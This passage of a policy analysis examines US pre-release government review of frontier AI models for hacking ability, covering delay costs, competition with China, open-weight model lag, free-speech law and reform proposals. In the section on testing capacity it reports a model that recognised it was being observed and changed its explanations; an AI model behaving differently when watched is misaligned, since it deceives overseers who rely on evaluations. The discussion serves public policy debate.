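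Even when the delay is equal, customers are always using models a month older than they could have been. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model a month behind the frontier is limited to tasks about 14 percent shorter. That loss affects defenders as well as everyone else, but it does not grow from year to year.

A 30-day review can also delay a release by much less than 30 days, because officials can test a model while its developer is still testing it. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk. A review during that time might not delay the release at all. AISI needed only four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest range. Amodei says that Anthropic has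 delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, so at least one leading developer thinks it can accept a delay of more than 30 days.

The review is harder to overlap with gated access, because the order gives the government access before other trusted partners. But 30 days is the maximum, and developers can negotiate a shorter period. Developers also already gate some of their strongest cyber models by choice, so not all of the delay from giving partners early access is due to government review.

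This argument assumes that work inside the company continues during the review. Staff reportedly face limits on how they may use a model under review. If those limits kept them from using it to build the next model, the review would slow development itself, and the delays would add up from one generation to the next. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the limits are. The White House could answer much of the objection about delay by publishing them.

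Sacks's worry about small updates is also partly right. Officials replied that minor updates would not have to go through the process. Yet Mythos Preview got better at hacking between AISI's April and May tests without a change of name. Exempting every update would miss such a jump, but reviewing them all would cause the slowdown Sacks feared. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would require a new review after "substantial modifications", so someone would have to decide which modifications are substantial.

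For businesses that buy AI services, uncertainty may be worse than a fixed delay. A hospital can plan around a 30-day wait for a model, but not around a review with no fixed end date. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*, a guide for IT executives, recommends contracts that specify who bears the cost if a review delays a model.

### The race with China

Sacks warned Trump that long reviews could hand China an advantage. Trump made a broader version of this argument in September, two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also sees the industry as driving the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

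The US has a lead over China that it could lose. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. More recent scores are consistent with that average. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier, though both scores have wide margins of error.

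If Chinese companies kept working at full speed and the US lost a month to reviews, the average US lead in released models would fall from seven months to six. Reviewing later models wouldn't shrink the lead further, because the delays wouldn't add up. Losing a month would be significant, since it is a quarter of the smallest lead on record, but review on this scale could not by itself put China ahead. American developers and the NSA would also have the new model during the review, so the delay would affect who could use it more than who had the best technology.

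ChinaTalk argues that even this overstates the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American releases. One method is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic alleged in February that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, and in September that a campaign by Alibaba had collected 151 million. If an American model comes out later, Chinese developers have to wait longer to copy it.

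According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that this copying, known as distillation, cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk considers an extreme case in which American developers hold their models back for six extra months. If copying gains Chinese developers about six months, the delay would also deprive them of about six months of material to copy, so the balance might hardly change.

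That estimate depends on thin evidence, including some experiments by DeepSeek. The one-for-one trade in the example also assumes that Chinese developers can't replace the missing material with their own work, and some of them probably could. A delay would also set China back less if defences against distillation work well, because its developers would learn less from each release. Anthropic reports early signs that hiding its models' reasoning has cut data collection for distillation by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects people to find ways around this.

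However, the distinction behind the argument seems sound. Delaying the release of a finished model sets the US back less than delaying its development. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to use up "a chunk of the US lead", but not all of it, and does not expect release delays to shrink the true gap. If the institute's figures are roughly right, the lead depends mainly on computing power, so decisions about chip exports affect it far more than a 30-day review would.

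In May, some officials cited China as a reason to review models. They told colleagues that without a review, China could use newly released American models to attack US infrastructure, Mint reported. Volt Typhoon's intrusions and the 2025 campaign run with Claude suggest that China has the interest and the means to do so. A successful attack on the power grid in a crisis could cost the US more than losing a month of AI sales.

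But to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from such an attack, officials would also need to know how likely a review is to prevent one. Nobody seems to have published an estimate, and the intrusions documented so far mostly used stolen credentials or models too weak to qualify for review. Sacks's side hasn't published an estimate of the harm from a 30-day delay either. Both sides are asking the public to accept a guess, though the guess about delay is based partly on measurements.

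Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could erase the American lead at once, rather than gain a month. But the risk of theft is a poor reason to review models before release, because testing does little to stop a thief and a government copy gives thieves another place to steal from. Protecting data centres addresses the risk more directly, and NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on AI for national security, also directs agencies to help companies do that, according to the Congressional Research Service.

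Amodei agrees with Trump about the stakes. In a November essay quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and rejected a full pause. But he wants development to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He and Trump seem to disagree mainly about how much of its lead the US can safely give up.

### Rules that suit large companies

Large developers can absorb the cost of a review more easily than small ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that putting one model through review costs a developer $5 million in staff time and secure computing. That would be 0.025% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for a start-up with $50 million.

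Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, sees a conflict of interest when leading AI developers call for safety rules. He thinks many of their fears are "very genuinely held", but in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* he said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic lack strong protection against cheaper rivals. A Mozilla report in September estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Rules that slowed those rivals would be worth a lot to companies about to sell shares.

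The argument over the May order fits this suspicion only in part. Both sides included very large companies. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had the highest-scoring model at the time, at 161, while Meta's best scored 155 and the latest from Musk's xAI scored 149. OpenAI broadly supported the review, and the owners of Meta and xAI reportedly opposed it. Although both positions look self-interested, OpenAI was supporting a review that would burden it before Meta, because a review that selects models by ability reaches the leaders first.

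Lawmakers can exempt small developers by setting a threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the policy consultant De Mooy (2026), lists several based on the computing power used in training: $10^{26}$ operations in the rescinded Biden order and in a draft federal bill, and $10^{25}$ in the European Union's AI Act. Start-ups can calculate their own figures in advance, and most would be far below either threshold.

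De Mooy warns that such a threshold is only a screen, and two of Epoch AI's estimates support her warning by suggesting that a threshold that exempts small developers may also exempt a capable model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, just below the European threshold, yet it scores about the same as GPT-5, for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of $6.6 \times 10^{25}$.

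Executive Order 14409 selects models by hacking ability and has no exemption for small companies. This makes sense for safety, since a dangerous model is equally dangerous whatever the size of the company that made it. At present few small companies could train a model that exceeds a high threshold, so the order would cost most of them nothing. But they can't be sure their models fall below the threshold, because it is classified. A public first screen, with the secret tests reserved for models that score above its cutoff, would let most small companies find out without having to ask.

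Concentration can also affect the organisations that use the models. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, according to De Mooy, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. She calls this "industrial policy without accountability". A bank on the list can repair its systems weeks before a competitor that is not on it. An exemption for small developers would not help a small bank, which needs published criteria and a way to apply.

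### Secret criteria and a company out of favour

Sacks warned that a future administration could turn the review into a weapon even if this one used it lightly. Officials replied that the order wouldn't bind a future administration, which is true but hardly addresses his concern. A president who wanted to punish a developer would find it easier with a classified benchmark, trained staff and companies already in the habit of asking the government first. That president could also issue a new order removing this one's limits on licensing.

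Critics can already point to Anthropic as an example. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company had sought limits on how the military could use its models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex", according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The Fable 5 shutdown came three months later.

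The restrictions apparently had some technical basis. Rasser reports that researchers at Amazon, which also develops AI models, had found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Commerce Department's letter ordering the restrictions followed within about a day. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Rasser found it unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim.

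The known facts fit retaliation and a hasty response to a real flaw equally well. Rasser thinks a reasonable observer could suspect personal animosity, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He writes that a structured process is needed even when the evidence is sound. Under the current arrangement, nobody outside government can rule out retaliation, which harms the government's credibility even if its officials acted properly.

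Rasser also answers those who expect any review agency to be captured by industry or politicians. He argues that this has already happened without an agency, since one company's untested claim led to a worldwide shutdown of another company's product. He would rather have Congress create an agency with defined powers and protection against such pressure. His argument is persuasive about what happened in June but less so about the long run, because anyone who captured an agency with legal power to stop releases would gain more influence.

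Some of the government's discretion over releases is unnecessary. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that parts of the review should be secret. But she points out that US export rules have long stated publicly how strong an encryption product or how fast a computer must be to need a licence, while officials kept their own assessment methods classified. Under her proposal, a model would be released automatically when the review period ends, unless officials cite a legal power to hold it back. They would also have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority.

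These rules would make it harder for officials to hide a grudge, but they could still classify their reasons. The government has instead moved toward less disclosure. Within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy.

### Can the agencies test models well?

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Ben Lorica (2026), an AI newsletter writer who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. He raises these questions about proposals to check models that developers use internally, but they apply equally to models about to go on sale. He would rather use existing laws to govern what people do with AI in each industry.

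Existing law works well where the user is a company that could lose its licence. A health regulator can punish a hospital that uses a model carelessly, but it has no power over a foreign hacker who uses the same model to attack the hospital. Sector rules can require the hospital to protect itself, but they are not a full substitute for scrutiny of model releases.

Lorica's question about criteria is harder to answer, and people on both sides of the debate accept that testing is weak. Binary Breakaway argues that real vetting would need test methods that do not yet exist and a long effort to agree on standards. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also finds that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants mandatory audits for frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets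 harder as models become more powerful.

When OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could evade oversight, the model sometimes recognised that it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly, Tom's Hardware reported. An official with 30 days and a fixed set of tests could easily misjudge such a model.

The problem is smaller for hacking than for most other dangers, because a test can show whether a model got into a network regardless of the reasons the model gives. The signed order, as published in the Federal Register, requires a benchmarking process "to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", although Binary Breakaway claims it contains no language about evaluating models. The NSA's job includes breaking into foreign networks, so it presumably employs people who can judge an attack. AISI has shown that a government body can build a test that distinguishes one model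 from the next, although its hardest range had a misconfigured router.

Deciding whether a model is safe to release takes more than a good test of its hacking ability. Officials would also have to judge its safeguards, its likely users and what attackers already have. It is much easier for them to find out what a model can break into and decide whom to warn. Doubts about officials' competence are therefore a stronger argument against letting them block releases than against giving them early access.

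The government's capacity is hard to judge from outside. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have and who should do the technical work. The order directed the government's personnel office to widen its hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, but relied on existing budgets. There seems to be no public count of the people who test models for the NSA.

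Private testers could fill some of the gap. MeriTalk reported that Gottheimer doubts they could replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. He also wants more staff and money for CISA, which would have to help utilities act on the results. His bill would generally require a developer to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but would let it release the model if the government missed its deadline. If the government were understaffed, models would then be released unexamined instead of being delayed indefinitely. This protects developers from a slow agency and gives the public a strong reason to insist on adequate staffing.

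### Would a ban on release violate free speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If publishing a model counts as speech, a rule that forbids its release without official approval could be a prior restraint.

The closest precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code, the version of a program that people write and read, for an encryption method he had developed as a graduate student. US export rules required a licence, so he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a federal appeals court in California ruled for him. They reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, so the licensing scheme was a prior restraint on speech.

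The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants lacked the usual protections, such as a short, fixed deadline and prompt review by a court. The rules nominally gave officials 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. The judges did not hold that the government may never require a licence.

Bernstein's victory is weaker than people often assume. The ruling is not binding, because the appeals court withdrew it later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they could. The ruling was also narrow, since the majority stressed that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge thought that encryption code mainly does a job and only occasionally expresses an idea.

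That dissent could be more persuasive in a case about AI models. People can learn a method by reading source code, but not by reading billions of numerical weights. However, researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, much as Bernstein wanted people to study his code. A developer that publishes weights would probably have a better claim than one that sells access to a hosted model, because officials could describe restrictions on the hosted model as regulating a service. A court might also accept a restraint on a model that can attack hospitals even if it would reject one on a mathematics paper.

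Executive Order 14409 mostly avoids the question of prior restraint, because it disclaims any licensing requirement for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models. The Fable shutdown came closer to a prior restraint. But in the first lawsuit over it, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, claimed instead that the government had no statutory authority for its directive, Rasser reported. A judge who agreed could rule against the government without deciding whether a model is speech.

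A law that let officials block releases could not avoid the First Amendment question as easily. The judges in Bernstein looked for protections similar to those De Mooy wants for other reasons. The automatic release in the Gottheimer-Lawler bill would provide one of them, a deadline, but a court would probably also want developers to have a quick way to challenge the NSA's recommendations. Congress would face less First Amendment risk if it required developers to submit models for testing but let them publish without waiting for approval.

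## Does review still help once open models catch up?

Critics object that government review may only postpone the danger. A review might keep a dangerous American model from attackers for a month, but half a year later anyone could be able to download an equally capable open-weight model and run it without safeguards.

A delay is still useful if defenders fix enough systems before open models catch up. The objection therefore depends on how long catching up takes and how many systems their owners can fix in that time.

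### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that scores about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general capabilities index. The gap in scores was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

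Unlike that index, which covers many skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. It compares two Chinese models with older American ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, made by the company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated office network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the office network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models at hacking even when it was new. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

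CAISI, the American testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The same article puts GLM-5.2 six months behind, but it compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, which is only about four months older than GLM-5.2. The newest figure, from October, is for GLM-5.2's successor and comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

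| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Best since January | 4 months |
| The National Law Review, on CAISI's May result | Overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated office network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

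The office network is closest to a real attack, although AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the office network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, so by that measure the lag was three months. But Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. The best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, those models wrote exploits that could take over the target for about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

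In December, the NCSC's Peter Haigh predicted that open models would probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months, Help Net Security reported. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so open models would catch up between January and March 2027 with that lag, or in May with a lag of eight months. Catching up could take longer. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Astra has since gone well beyond both.

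### Cheaper models that are good enough

Attackers don't have to wait for an open model as good as Astra. In August XBOW, which sells automated hacking tests, reported that models below the top tier had become much better at hacking. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) lists GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among them. Six months earlier, such models had struggled with moderately complex tasks. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said the important change was that these models had become good enough to be worth their price, not that they were catching up with the frontier.

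OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by then a near-frontier model, missed 10 percent of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's tests, compared with 40 percent for GPT-5. It also did better without a program's source code than an earlier model did with it. This matters for infrastructure because outside attackers seldom have the source code.

A low price lets an attacker try repeatedly. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus attempt cost as much as 71 with V4-Pro. Repetition helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the office network is one in ten, 20 independent attempts would give it an 88 percent chance of at least one success. On a live network, each failure also gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker, so cheap repetition works best against organisations that don't monitor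 their networks, including many small utilities.

These models are unlikely to count as covered frontier models. R&D World pointed out in June that cheap open-weight models fell below the threshold set by Executive Order 14409.

### What a head start is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a head start could achieve. Suppose a new model can break into a certain group of infrastructure systems, and each day the owners repair a fixed share $r$ of those still exposed. After $t$ days, the share still exposed is

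$$E(t) = (1-r)^t$$

Thirty days is the longest review the order allows, and 150 days is roughly a five-month lag. The last column adds the two together.

| Repaired each day | Exposed after 30 days | Exposed after 150 days | Exposed after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.2% | 94% | 74% | 70% |

If owners repair exposed systems at 2 percent a day, they have repaired nearly all of them by the time open models catch up. At 0.2 percent, which might be the rate for operational technology (OT), almost three quarters are still exposed. A head start therefore helps infrastructure, where repair is slow, less than it helps systems that owners can repair quickly.

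Even the slower rate may be too fast for OT. At that rate, owners would take 346 days to repair half of their systems, almost the same as the 358 days that IBM and Red Hat cite for components of business software.

How much a review helps depends on whether the model's safeguards hold after public release. If they do, defenders have about 150 days before an open model catches up, and the review adds up to 30 more. In the example, the extra 30 days lower the share of systems still exposed from 74 to 70 percent for slow owners and from 5 to 3 percent for fast ones. If the safeguards fail on the day of release, or the developer publishes the weights, defenders have only the review period, and slow owners would repair just 6 percent of their systems in 30 days.

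Faster repair would help slow owners much more than another month to make repairs. If they repaired 0.4 percent of their remaining exposed systems each day instead of 0.2 percent, 55 percent of their systems would still be exposed after 150 days, instead of 74 percent.

### Where the example is too simple

The owners in the example start repairs on the first day, but in a confidential review they have to wait for a warning. If the warning takes 20 days to arrive, even the fast owners have 82 percent of their systems exposed on day 30, instead of 55 percent.

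A fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so they may not have to wait for a model as good as the defenders', although the example also assumes that they do. On October 29 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. An attacker with a weaker open model could therefore exploit a flaw that only a stronger closed model could have found. Firefox can update itself once a fix ships, but plant equipment often can't, and the NCSC expects faster exploitation to threaten poorly secured OT in particular.

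Attackers also have methods that don't depend on Astra. The groups that used ARTEX mostly ran it on DeepSeek, and the hackers who reached exposed controllers in 2026 needed no exploit. A head start on Astra's abilities would not have helped defenders against these attackers.

Owners also don't repair systems at a constant rate. They usually fix the easy ones first, and some equipment has no vendor left to patch it. If 30 percent of systems can never be repaired and owners fix 2 percent of the remaining repairable ones each day, a third of all systems are still exposed after 150 days, compared with 5 percent if every system could be repaired. But an alarming test result might persuade owners to act faster, and they can sometimes disconnect a device in an afternoon when patching it would take months. For old equipment, the head start is probably most useful for disconnecting or shielding it.

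Reviewing closed models also helps forecast threats. If open models trail by about half a year, a test of the best closed model shows roughly what attackers may be able to run without safeguards next year. A utility could use that information to decide which outages to schedule first. This benefit depends on open models catching up, so the objection about open models doesn't undermine it. But utilities benefit only if someone publishes the results, as AISI did for Zero Energy, and American officials have kept theirs secret.

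### Testing open models before publication

Governments could test open-weight models too. The case for testing them is stronger than for hosted models, because published weights can't be recalled. Tech Policy Press argued in August that banning open models was "a terrible idea" but that they shouldn't be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. Dario Amodei wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

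The tests of Kimi K3 suggest how review of open models could work. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, four days before that deadline. Other developers could also host a model before publishing its weights, so that testers can examine it while it can still be withdrawn. But four days leaves little time to act on a bad result, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run.

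Because users can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, testers would also have to measure how well it can hack without them.

A testing requirement would have a serious gap, because American law would bind American developers but could hardly make Chinese developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek delay their releases. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. A short test is much milder than a shutdown, but slow or unpredictable testing could have some of the same effect.

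Washington has so far chosen not to ask for such tests, even voluntary ones. On August 4, officials told leading AI companies that the framework exempts open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. His objection is a reason to avoid detailed rules, but a test of what a model can break into doesn't go out of date so easily. The exemption may be temporary. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, citing American press reports, said officials might review an exempt open model later if its abilities jumped.

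CAISI tests Chinese models outside the framework, though sometimes only after anyone can download them. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models (CAISI's assessment of the model). Such tests can't delay a release, but operators can learn from them what capabilities attackers now have.

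### Limits on Chinese models

Many of the proposals in Washington concern who may use Chinese models. In October the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In November that committee's chairman and his counterpart on homeland security asked the government to ban all Chinese models from its systems and contracts and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

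The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions. The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. If a water company lets such a model write code for its controllers, a problem could go unnoticed for years.

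This is a reasonable case for keeping these models out of sensitive systems, but the objection about open models still stands. A ban on federal use would not stop an Iranian hacker from using DeepSeek. It could also leave some defenders with a more expensive tool or none. The National Law Review reported that by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models.

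Limits on supply could do more because they might lengthen the lag. On November 16 the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control once they publish the weights. Chips are a plausible chokepoint, but the effect on infrastructure could be modest. In the example, lengthening the lag from five months to eight would reduce the share of slowly repaired systems still exposed when attackers caught up from 74 percent to 62 percent.

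The administration has considered tougher measures. It favoured bans on specific Chinese models over a blanket ban, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported. But by mid-October the government had not used claims that Chinese open-weight developers copied American models as grounds to put them on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In November it was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure wouldn't stop an attack, but it would help officials identify infrastructure companies that depend on these models.

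### No restriction

Some people oppose restricting open models. The International Center for Law & Economics wants a healthy mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and would drop export controls that fail. The case for spreading defensive tools has some force for infrastructure, because the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and open models are among the cheapest ways to widen access.

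Open models also suit some operators better. A plant can run one on its own computers without sending data to the developer, and nobody can switch it off remotely. After the Fable shutdown, that is a practical advantage for a hospital or power company outside the United States. But many small utilities have no one to set up such a model, and attackers get the same low price and freedom from the developer's control.

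The companies on both sides have money at stake. Open models widen the market for Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models while reportedly lobbying in private to restrict the Chinese ones.

By late November the administration's position on American models was closest to this option. A White House official described its policy on open-weight AI as "strong support", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. That support makes sense while open models are well behind closed ones at hacking. But if Haigh is right about 2027, an open model as capable as Astra could be released under rules that don't require anyone to test it first.

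## What would narrower or stronger scrutiny look like?

Proposals for changing the American review range from publishing its rules to requiring companies to get permission before developing a model. They differ on which models to cover, who does the testing, what happens after a bad result, what the public learns and how a developer can challenge a decision. The strictest designs would not necessarily protect infrastructure best, because blocking a release does not fix vulnerable equipment such as pump controllers.

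### What could follow a bad result

Executive Order 14409 sets no consequence for a bad test result. While officials were still considering the order, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed barring developers from winning federal contracts unless they pass a review, a fairly mild consequence. CNA reported that the plan would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead the work on requirements, and a permanent office in the Commerce Department would enforce them.

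The plan relies on the government's buying power, so it avoids most of the free-speech problems of a ban. But a developer that earned only 2 percent of its revenue from the government might give up the contracts and release the model anyway. Officials could also use contracts to punish a company they disliked, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has already raised suspicions of this.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, relies on audits. Developers would publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and private verification organisations overseen by the Commerce Department would audit them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports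 that the audits would take place twice a year. A company that released a frontier model every 49 days, the median gap in early 2026, would release three or four models between audits. The audits would therefore be better at checking how a company manages risk than at catching one dangerous model.

The sponsors later split up the draft and put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). AP reported that Democrats will have another chance to pass rules when they take control of Congress next year.

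For three years, the draft would also override state laws on how companies build models. Tam's *United States* reports that California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, that New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Unions and Americans for Responsible Innovation oppose the override, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Models' hacking ability has been doubling every few months, so three years is a long time to suspend state rules.

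Other proposals would let the government stop a release. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill, which ties release to the NSA's recommendations, covers help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, according to MeriTalk. Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

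Anthropic has sent Congress a draft bill that would give the government a much narrower power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and big enough to cause over $1 billion in losses or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. It would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

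A model likely to enable another attack on the scale of NotPetya, which cost just three of its victims nearly $1 billion, would probably qualify, but one that helped criminals shut down one small waterworks after another might not. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. That would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but Anthropic is the company that would have benefited in June.

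The strictest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and require companies to get government authorisation to develop other advanced models and approval to deploy them. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. For infrastructure, the bill's most useful provision may be the power to order a dangerous system to be modified or disconnected from the internet, which is less drastic than a ban.

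### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline that circulated in November, would regulate AI somewhat like nuclear material. It contains no legislative text and is not a bill before Congress.

The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. Under the outline, NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would write and publish a similar scale for AI within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. For example, one level might require an isolated test network and the next gated access.

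Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check each model's safeguards during development.

The outline gives the examiners no general power to stop a release and developers no way to appeal. Its main penalties concern AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where a company that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability. It is unclear what would happen to a company that sold only to the public and ignored an examiner.

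OpenAI's voluntary version shows why the legal right of access matters. In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". But an assessor from Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

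A federal examiner could insist on seeing the messages. But examiners who spend years at one company may start to share its outlook, so the government would have to rotate them.

### Who should do the testing

The director of the NSA currently both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and don't depend on developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision. This is probably the easiest reform to adopt because it leaves the rest of the order intact.

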